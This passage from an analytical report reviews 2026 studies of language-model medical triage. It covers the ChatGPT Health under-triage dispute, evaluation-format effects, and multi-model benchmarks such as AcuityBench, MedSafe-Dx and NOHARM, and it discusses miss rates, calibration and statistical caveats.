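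The results conflict on whether final diagnosis is a strength of these models. It was the easiest task in the textbook cases that Rao and colleagues used, but the hardest of the three decisions in *ER-Reason*, where the models had no list of options to choose from.

The clearest agreement is that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that a model handles the rest of the case well. In the study by Rao and colleagues, models often named the correct disease after failing to list the right possibilities. Brodeur warns that a correct diagnosis may come with unnecessary tests. Mehandru and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis after misjudging some of the evidence.

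Most of the errors that Brodeur and Mehandru describe involve too much care, such as a bone marrow biopsy for Crohn's disease or hospital admission for someone whom the emergency physician sent home. Rao and colleagues' scoring cannot distinguish too much care from too little, because an unnecessary test and a missing one both count as a failure.

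## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over it

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, is the best-known evidence of recommendations from a reasoning model that sick people wait. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, and Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, ran their main test between 9 and 11 January.

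ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 9% of its answers on cases with a single correct level. The 52% under-triage rate applies only to emergencies, and the main test contained just two of them. News coverage often left out these details. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, written for British GPs, reported that the service under-triaged more than half of its cases.

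### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 960 prompts (30 × 2 × 16), each in a new conversation.

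Three of the study's physicians set the reference answers from clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. They accepted a single triage level for 15 scenarios and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 15.

Ramaswamy and colleagues always required the service to give its letter, a confidence rating and an explanation of at most 150 words. They instructed it to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

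These are the results for the scenarios with one correct level:

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

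### The two emergencies behind the 52%

The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, and all 33 were C. The 64 answers came from two scenarios, the asthma attack and the diabetic ketoacidosis described earlier. After a reviewer objected that two scenarios were a small base for the main claim, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta. The table shows how many answers were under-triaged.

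| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The headline figure would have been 8% if the researchers had picked the stroke instead of the asthma attack, and 17% if they had used all six emergencies. None of these percentages estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general, because each depends mainly on which emergencies the researchers chose.

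The asthma failure is still serious. In one answer the service described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" and then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In several answers it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the service recognises emergencies with a classic appearance but misses those where the danger comes from how the illness is developing.

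The symptoms-only asthma case is weaker evidence because it keeps D as the reference answer but leaves out the carbon dioxide, oxygen and peak-flow readings, which were much of the reason for calling the case an emergency. Without this case, the under-triage rate is 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

In the ketoacidosis cases, the service sent the patient to the emergency room every time when given only the symptoms, but got five of 16 wrong when also given blood tests that confirmed the diagnosis. One possible explanation is that the symptoms alone could have meant something severe, while the test results looked mild. Because even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency care, this would be a failure of responsiveness. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so it is weak evidence for a pattern that nobody had predicted.

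The paper also highlights that four of those five errors involved Black patients. With eight answers per group, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Across all the urgent and emergency cases, the service under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data are compatible with a difference of up to 14 percentage points against Black patients.

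### What 128 correct answers are worth

By the rule of three, no misses in 128 independent emergencies would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 3/128, or 2.3%. That bound is too low, because the 128 answers came from only four scenarios, each repeated 32 times with small changes. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised the same objection to the whole test, saying that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if most of the changes make no difference.

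In the asthma and ketoacidosis answers, the correlation between answers to the same scenario is about 0.67, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only two scenarios. At that correlation, the 128 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones, and the upper bound is 40%. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper bound to 53%.

Even those bounds apply only to emergencies as recognisable as these four. The researchers tested these emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

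Another reviewer doubted that emergencies matter much here, since people in real danger are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. This objection applies more to the textbook cases than to the asthma case. Someone who suddenly cannot speak or move an arm may well call for help at once, but someone who has been wheezing for 12 hours and can still talk might plausibly ask a chatbot whether it can wait.

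### Too much urgency for mild problems

The service over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 83 of 128 answers, though it never sent any of them to the emergency room. Missing test results explain much of this. It over-triaged in 61 of the 64 answers without test results and 22 of the 64 with them. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat, it correctly advised monitoring at home in all 16 variants that included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test, it told the patient to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 variants, often to get that test.

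Some of these errors are debatable. The case of a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding accounts for 31 of the 83. The reference answer is to monitor at home, but many people would think it sensible to see a doctor within a few weeks.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the errors at both ends of the scale to central-tendency bias, in which the service picks middle options too often. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The service chose the emergency room in all 128 answers about textbook emergencies. It also did so in 22 of 32 answers about Bell's palsy, for which the reference answer was C. Bell's palsy is a sudden weakness of one side of the face, and facial weakness can also be a sign of stroke. A simpler explanation is that the service reacts strongly to well-known danger signs, whether or not they indicate an emergency in that patient.

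### A friend's remark and stated confidence

Comments from friends and relatives had a clear effect in the cases with two acceptable levels. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in 8 of 240 without one. The researchers asked each question only once, but the 8 shifts without a comment roughly show how much the answers vary for other reasons.

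The comments had a less alarming effect than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes comments that played down the symptoms, but some comments raised a false alarm instead. It also says that most shifts were towards less urgent care, which was true of 21 of the 40 shifts, counting those that happened without a comment. Of the 32 answers that shifted after a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, comments made no significant difference to under-triage.

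The service's confidence was little help in finding its errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the discrimination score is about 0.61. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not significantly predict which were right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

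### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again with and without test results and in 16 variants, for 224 answers. The banner appeared in 41 of them.

For one 27-year-old, who had thought of a specific method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so adding them should not have changed the result. For a patient whose antidepressant had stopped working, adding the blood tests raised the count from seven to 16.

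The paper describes the banner as inverted, appearing more reliably for patients at lower risk. The counts only slightly support this. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers for patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 for those with active thoughts but no method, and two of 32 for the patient with passive thoughts. Nearly all of these appearances came from two scenarios. The researchers wrote in their reply to the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. The banner is better described as erratic, which is still a problem. It belongs to the platform and appears below the model's reply, so the fault may not lie in the model's reasoning.

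### One letter or free text

The peer reviewers had already questioned the forced choice. One suggested letting the service answer freely and then assigning each reply to a triage level. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format because it made answers easy to compare, but listed it as a limitation.

In a March 2026 paper, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, of Macquarie University in Sydney, argued that the test's format had caused the failure. The revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), keeps the original experiment, adds a closer replication and withdraws part of the first conclusion.

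The original experiment used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models answered three wordings of each scenario in the exam-style format, five times each, for 1,275 answers. They then answered two patient-style wordings of each scenario with no required format, five times each, for another 850. Two language models assigned a triage level to each of these free-text replies. On matching wordings, accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% in free text.

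The most striking result came from one asthma case. The researchers kept the medical content the same, changed only the form of the answer, and ran each model 25 times in each condition. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
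| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Other results in the same experiment suggest that requiring a letter answer does not fully explain the errors. When the researchers described the asthma attack in a short patient-style message, all five models chose the emergency level in all 25 runs, despite still having to answer with a letter. With a longer patient-style message, they did so in only 12 of 25 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency level in all five runs with the structured wording but in none of the five with the longer message. The wording of the case therefore also mattered a great deal, although the instructions differed between the structured and patient-style versions too.

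The results on the original prompts from the ChatGPT Health test were even harder to attribute to the forced-choice format. Despite that format, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case and all 16 of the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of the asthma variants and nine of the ketoacidosis variants. On ketoacidosis, it was right in all eight variants without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with such a comment. Removing the format did not help with asthma either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had both recommended emergency care on the exact prompt, but none of the five models did so in either of two attempts when all the test's instructions were removed.

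### The original cases on six newer models

For the replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original vignettes, but only the variant with a white man and no comment or obstacle. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats: the exact prompt, the original wording without the answer format, a rewrite in a patient's voice with a free-text answer, and the same rewrite with a one-letter answer. A language model wrote the rewrites. A physician compared all 60 with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

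Across all the vignettes, the format made a modest difference. The models scored 81.8% on the exact prompt, 80.6% without the answer format, 78.7% on the patient-style rewrites when they answered in free text, and 84.4% on the same rewrites when they answered with a single letter. ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes, so it was about as accurate overall as these models.

Answers to the four emergency vignettes depended much more on the format. This table shows how many answers recommended going to the emergency room now. The ChatGPT Health figures cover all 16 variants, and a range means the two machine judges disagreed.

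| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, exact prompt | Six models, exact prompt | Six models, rewrite, one letter | Six models, rewrite, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 |
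| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Free text now produced more under-triage than forced choice, the reverse of the earlier asthma result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore say their claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage does not hold in general.

The free-text failures were milder than the 50% figure suggests, because all of them amounted to advice to be seen the same day. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored this as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", because they had to rate the main recommendation and ignore any conditions.

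Much of the trouble comes from the scale having no level for "today", which a doctor might well say to someone who is ill but not in immediate danger. A same-day visit is technically within 24 to 48 hours, but a patient who reads "24 to 48 hours" may reasonably wait until the next evening. A model that would otherwise answer "today" must therefore overstate or understate the urgency, and a small change in the question can change which it does.

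The correct answer to the asthma case is also in dispute. The physician who checked the answers did not think D was the only defensible level. In a follow-up on 15 answers, chosen largely because they were hard to score, that physician's preferred level fell within the original reference range only six times. This disagreement is a reason not to treat every C as a dangerous mistake, although one physician, who is also an author, can't overturn a reference answer that three others set from guidelines.

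### How much the format explains

The replication doesn't show that the exam-style prompt made ChatGPT Health fail. Six other models received the same prompt for the asthma case with test results and recommended the emergency room in all 12 answers, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. The difference must therefore come from the model, from how OpenAI had set up the service, or from the details added in the other 15 variants. Those details can't fully explain it, because ChatGPT Health also chose C instead of the emergency room on the variant that the six models saw.

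Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the fairest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to that one variant of each emergency vignette, where it under-triaged one of four, or 25%. Comparing like with like makes sense, but this comparison is too generous because it depends on the symptoms-only asthma case, which the service got right on that variant and wrong on all 15 others.

The format could still have made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is. In free text, it might have told the asthma patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency room if the wheezing got worse. Nobody in this dispute has tested whether it would. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They tested other models instead, but not GPT-5 mini, the small model named in the study log.

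Their measurements have other weaknesses. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the free-text answers and were also among the six models tested. Their scores differed on 11.5% of the patient-style answers. In most formats, the researchers ran each case only twice per model, which is too few to draw conclusions about any one model. Because every format produced a new answer, they also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

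In the experiment with 25 runs, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time when it answered in its own words, but only four times in 25 when it had to choose a letter, although it had the same facts about the same patient. A patient following the letter would usually have waited. A defender of the models might say that a result which depends this much on the format reveals more about the test than about the model, but in this experiment a reliable adviser should have given the same advice in both formats. The inconsistency matters outside the laboratory because a hospital or insurer that builds a model into its software will often want a category rather than a paragraph.

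The defender has a better case on the later free-text results. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" differs from "go now", but it is not bad advice for someone who can check their ketones. Scoring it the same as an unqualified "within 24 to 48 hours" makes the model look less consistent than it is. A doctor who had to reduce the same advice to one of four letters might also hesitate between C and D.

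Changing the instructions can also shift accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, the best result in the study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%, though it scored above 80% in every other format. With this instruction, the Claude models scored lower with extended reasoning than without it (81.7% versus 86.7% for Opus, and 83.3% versus 85.0% for Sonnet). Each model answered the 60 cases only once, so the gaps are three answers for Opus and one for Sonnet, too few to show that reasoning makes triage worse.

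### OpenEvidence on the same prompts

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that searches medical literature before answering. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang worked on both this study and the ChatGPT Health study.

OpenEvidence under-triaged in eight of its 64 answers to emergency cases (12.5%), all on versions that gave only symptoms. It under-triaged none of the versions with test results, whereas ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 18 of 32. Comments from friends and relatives had no detectable effect. These results are further evidence that the exam-style prompt doesn't force a model to under-triage, though the two tests took place at different times and OpenEvidence serves different users.

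OpenEvidence missed emergencies a quarter as often as ChatGPT Health, but its overall accuracy was almost the same if refusals count as wrong. Of the 480 cases with one correct level, it refused 31 and got 71.3% of the other 449 right. That is about 320 correct answers, compared with 318 for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence also over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases for which it gave a level, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

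OpenEvidence responded to 65 of the 960 prompts with a request for more evidence instead of a triage level. Jia and colleagues sensibly count these responses as a separate outcome, since deferring can be right when information is missing. But OpenEvidence deferred only in symptoms-only cases that called for home care or a routine appointment, so deferral prevented none of the eight missed emergencies, all of which also lacked test results.

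### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI welcomed the research but said the test did not reflect how people use the service. According to Digital Health Insights, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context in response to follow-up questions. Pulse reports that the company also said it continually updates the model.

Ramaswamy and colleagues anticipated the first objection, arguing that a service that fails with clear, complete information is unlikely to do better when real patients leave things out. This is plausible, but less information can also make a model more cautious. ChatGPT Health handled ketoacidosis better without the blood tests than with them, and the five models in the Australian experiment did best on the shortest description of the asthma attack.

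The researchers' argument also doesn't address what follow-up questions might achieve. In the Australian replication, about 60% of the free-text answers made seeking more urgent care conditional on something the model didn't yet know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted patient replies, so that every model can ask its questions and receive the same facts. OpenAI's defence is reasonable but will remain unproven until the company or someone else publishes results from such a test on ChatGPT Health.

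The number of people affected by the problem is also unclear. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health for health information. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) gives a similar figure for health questions put to ChatGPT as a whole, which seems more likely because ChatGPT Health was only weeks old.

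The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health but does not seem to have published a retest yet. The nearest substitute is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of newer chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk answers, one of them severely. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. ChatGPT-5.5's miss rate of 8% is far lower than 28 of 32, but the cases were different, so the improvement could come from easier questions as well as a better model.

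## Many models on the same triage cases

The dispute over ChatGPT Health concerns a few emergencies and a single service. Comparisons that give many models the same cases can show whether stronger models triage more safely. The 2026 comparisons suggest that weak models miss far more emergencies than strong ones, but that among strong models the overall score is a poor predictor of how many emergencies each will miss.

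### Sixteen models in a German emergency department

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used records from a German university hospital. The study covered all 16,107 adult walk-in visits between October 2023 and February 2024, so nobody could pick cases that suited the models. Each record contained the type of complaint, the vital signs and any further notes. The models chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index and decided whether the patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice. The researchers compared these answers with the triage nurse's.

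Their main measure was quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing level 1 with level 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as confusing level 3 with level 4. The formula is

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between the model's level and the nurse's. D(chance) is what that average would be if the model assigned its levels at random, in the same proportions.

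Suppose nurses put 10% of patients at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, and a model uses each level as often as the nurses do. D(chance) is then 0.72. If the model is one level off for 30% of patients and right about the rest, kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.72, or 0.58.

Kappa in the German study ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. With the mix of patients in the example, a kappa of 0.18 would mean being one level off for about 59% of patients, and 0.75 would mean about 18%. The 0.75 came from a prompt that took the model through triage step by step, and no other result reached substantial agreement, usually defined as a kappa above 0.6. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting seems to matter more than a model's architecture or size. That leaves open whether reasoning ability helps, which other comparisons address more directly. The study appeared in June 2026, so its models are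 older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released that September.

Kappa counts a patient placed one level too low the same as one placed one level too high, so two models with the same kappa can pose very different risks. It is also calculated with the nurse's level as the correct answer, so a model that avoided some of the nurses' errors would score worse for it.

Agreement on where to send the patient was poor, with a kappa of 0.30 or less for every model. These values may make agreement look worse than it was, because kappa can be low even when most decisions match. If nurses had sent 90% of patients to the emergency department, a model that also sent 90% there and matched the nurses on 87% of patients would have a kappa of only 0.28.

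The models were also systematically overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between their stated confidence and how often they matched the nurse, ranged from 0.099 to 0.355. At an error of 0.355, a model that reported 90% confidence on average would have matched the nurse only about 55% of the time. When the researchers reran cases, the answers varied substantially in 23% of them.

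A larger study seems to have found similar results, though the details come from a vendor's summary. OwnYourAI reports that seven models made triage decisions on 39,375 patients at another university emergency department, and that the highest kappa for agreement with physicians was 0.467.

### Clear and disputed cases in AcuityBench

Real records show what a nurse decided, which may not be what the patient needed. *AcuityBench*, from Columbia University, instead uses answers that emergency physicians agreed on. It combines five collections of cases. Its clear cases are those with a single agreed level of urgency.

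| Source | Cases | Clear cases | Average accuracy of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an AI assistant, from the HealthBench test | 369 | 250 | 79.4% |
| Posts on a Reddit medical forum | 362 | 180 | 61.1% |
| Vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study | 78 | 44 | 72.2% |
| Synthetic messages to a doctor's office, with extracts from a record | 60 | 19 | 59.8% |
| Vignettes from a 2015 test of symptom checkers | 45 | 34 | 59.6% |

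Models did best on the HealthBench conversations, partly because three-quarters of the clear cases there are emergencies, the level that models recognise most easily. Accuracy varied more on the Reddit posts, ranging from 37% to 85%.

The five physicians who rated each unlabelled case could choose a single level or two neighbouring ones. To measure disagreement, Linzmayer and colleagues took every pair of physicians, squared the number of levels between their answers, and averaged the results. They put cases with an average above 0.75 into a separate ambiguous set.

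This rule allows a fair amount of disagreement. If three physicians choose C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and two choose D (go to the emergency department now), six of the ten pairs of physicians differ by one level, so the average difference is 0.6. The case counts as clear, with C as the answer, and a model that answers D has over-triaged it even though two of the five physicians also chose D. If one physician chooses B, three choose C and one chooses D, the average is 1.0 and the case is ambiguous.

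On the 217 ambiguous cases, the models' answers clustered more tightly than the physicians'. A model that gives the same answer five times on such a case is consistent, but its answers don't show how much doctors would disagree. One physician later reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with GPT-5.4's chosen level on ten and with the original panel's middle rating on six. Nobody could fairly score a model as right or wrong on cases like these, so it makes sense to keep them separate from the rest.

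### Fewer errors or different errors

The researchers ran the models in April 2026. Each model answered every case twice over, once by choosing a letter and once in free text, which a judging model then converted to a level. These are the results for seven of the 12 models on the 527 clear cases:

| Model | Letter: accuracy | Letter: over-triage | Letter: under-triage | Free text: accuracy | Free text: under-triage |
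|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

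GPT-5.4 is about a year newer than GPT-4.1, but with letter answers it got only two more cases right. It under-triaged about 33 fewer cases and over-triaged about 31 more. This shift barely changes average accuracy, but it makes the newer model preferable for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary trip. In free text, GPT-5.4 was better overall, under-triaging about 43 fewer cases and over-triaging only 12 more.

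Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to under-triage less, but this is mostly because the weakest models did badly on both measures. Among the eight models that scored above 70% with letter answers, the correlation between accuracy and under-triage is about zero, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. GPT-5-mini was seven percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but under-triaged four times as often.

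The GPT-5-mini result is also relevant to ChatGPT Health, because the log from the study of that service lists a version of the model. GPT-5-mini over-triaged less than any other model and under-triaged more than all but two, both open models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. This makes it more plausible that the service's missed emergencies came partly from the underlying model. However, on the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, GPT-5-mini got 84% of the 44 clear cases right, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are differences of only one case and three cases, respectively.

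Answering in free text instead of letters raised the average under-triage rate from 11.5% to 23.8% and cut over-triage from 17.9% to 4.7%. Every model shifted in this direction. In emergencies, the free-text answers often opened with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the reasons to go to the emergency department. Some patients would read that far and act on those reasons, so the higher rate may overstate the danger. The judging model isn't an obvious source of the shift, because it agreed with two human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other.

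*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether a model asks for missing information before it gives advice, which a four-letter scale does not measure. It used 500 cases built from medical dialogues, each revealed in up to three stages. At each stage the right action was to ask a question or to recommend self-care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. The score, macro-F1, combines how often a model is right when it chooses an action with how often it chooses that action when a case needs it, then averages over the four actions.

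Eleven models scored between 31 and 50 out of 100 with no instructions. When the researchers added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, scores rose to between 47 and 63. Even then, when the right action was to ask a question, only a third of answers did just that. The most common error was recommending care too early. This weakens OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT Health's follow-up questions would make up for incomplete first messages, although the researchers tested the models and not ChatGPT Health itself.

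Some of these failures are debatable. When told "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down, listed symptoms that would justify calling 911, and then asked some questions. Hua and colleagues think the reply should have focused on the questions, because a dizzy person may struggle to find them at the end, but putting the stroke warning signs first is also reasonable. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified all the answers. The human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee.

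### The newest models

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), published on 1 October by the clinical software company Cortico, includes the current leading models. Twenty models read 900 synthetic patient summaries with no vital signs or test results, and could flag one dangerous condition in each for the clinician to act on. A model loses seven points for failing to flag a serious case, and one point for flagging a harmless case or naming the wrong danger in a serious one. A perfect model scores 100, and a program that raises the same alarm for every patient scores zero.

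| Model | Score | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-6 Astra, which solved almost all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, missed about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 (95% ranges: 1.3 to 3.0% for Astra, 1.1 to 3.1% for GPT-5.2). Astra's higher score comes almost entirely from raising fewer false alarms, which is still progress for a crowded hospital.

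The three models that ran without extended reasoning had the highest miss rates, from 15% to 49%. Two were Llama models, an older open family from Meta, and the third was Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. All three were also smaller or older than the leaders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The miss rates would probably be higher for real patients. Cortico excluded cases whose right answer was unclear, and in an earlier audit, models gave unsafe answers on 27.0% of the cases that Cortico's exclusion rules would remove, compared with 14.8% of those they would keep. Cortico also validated its scoring rules using judgments from AI reviewers, some of which were models in the ranking.

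In the first version of the test, the answer key differed from a later review on 37 of 142 cases. The strongest models lost most of their points there for answers rated safe in the review, such as flagging a torn aorta in a patient with tearing chest pain.

### Harmful recommendations and general ability

Triage tests measure whether a patient is sent to the right place, but not whether the rest of the advice would cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured that harm on 100 written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Most of the cases are less urgent than those in an emergency department, but they are real and came with the missing information typical of real questions. The researchers edited them to protect privacy and added details where a specialist needed them.

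They graded harm in four steps:

1. Language models proposed tests, drugs, referrals and other actions for each case, good and bad, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 distinct options.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9.
3. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harm of commission.
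4. Ratings of 1 and 9 marked potentially severe harm, with milder grades closer to the middle.

Across 31 models, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from about 9% to 22%. A reference program that always recommended reassurance alone would have caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, so every model was better than doing nothing by this measure. The weakest models made more severe errors in total than the reference program (about 40, compared with 29), but in fewer cases.

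Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones. A typical severe omission is failing to order a test that would have caught a dangerous disease, which resembles under-triage. The 76.6% is partly due to how the test works, since omissions would have made up 64% of severe errors for a program that picked actions at random. The researchers also acknowledge that their automated grader often counts an action as missing when the model implied it without stating it.

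A 2026 version of the study gives an example of a harmful commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in that plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake even though it had been among the safest models in the 2025 version.

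Wu and colleagues also checked whether well-known benchmarks predict safety. Safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. It did not correlate significantly with scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the Humanity's Last Exam questions or the medical exam questions in MedQA. No benchmark predicted how completely a model covered the important actions.

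If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.61 means that the model with the higher GPQA-Diamond score would also be the safer one in about 71% of pairs. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but still a weak basis for choosing between two models. The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 31 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.79.

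Being a reasoning model did not predict safety either. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but DeepSeek R1 was among the five models with the fewest severe errors and o4-mini was among the two with the most. Reasoning models showed slightly more restraint, meaning they recommended fewer actions of doubtful value. However, o3-mini, the most restrained model, covered all the important actions in only 28% of cases. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint, which suggests that a model can become more precise by leaving out things the patient needs.

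The 2026 version adds ten rewritten forms of each case, for 1,100 questions in all. Results for different forms of the same case had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85, so the effective sample size is only about 115 to 185 independent questions. Rare severe errors are therefore hard to measure even on a test of this size.

### Average accuracy and the worst errors

Every dangerous mistake is an error, so a model's accuracy limits how many it can make, but that limit can be high. At 85.3% accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 77 errors on the clear cases in *AcuityBench*. If all of them had been missed emergencies, it would have missed about 30% of the 262 emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate but missed only two emergencies when it answered with a letter, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 2.4%.

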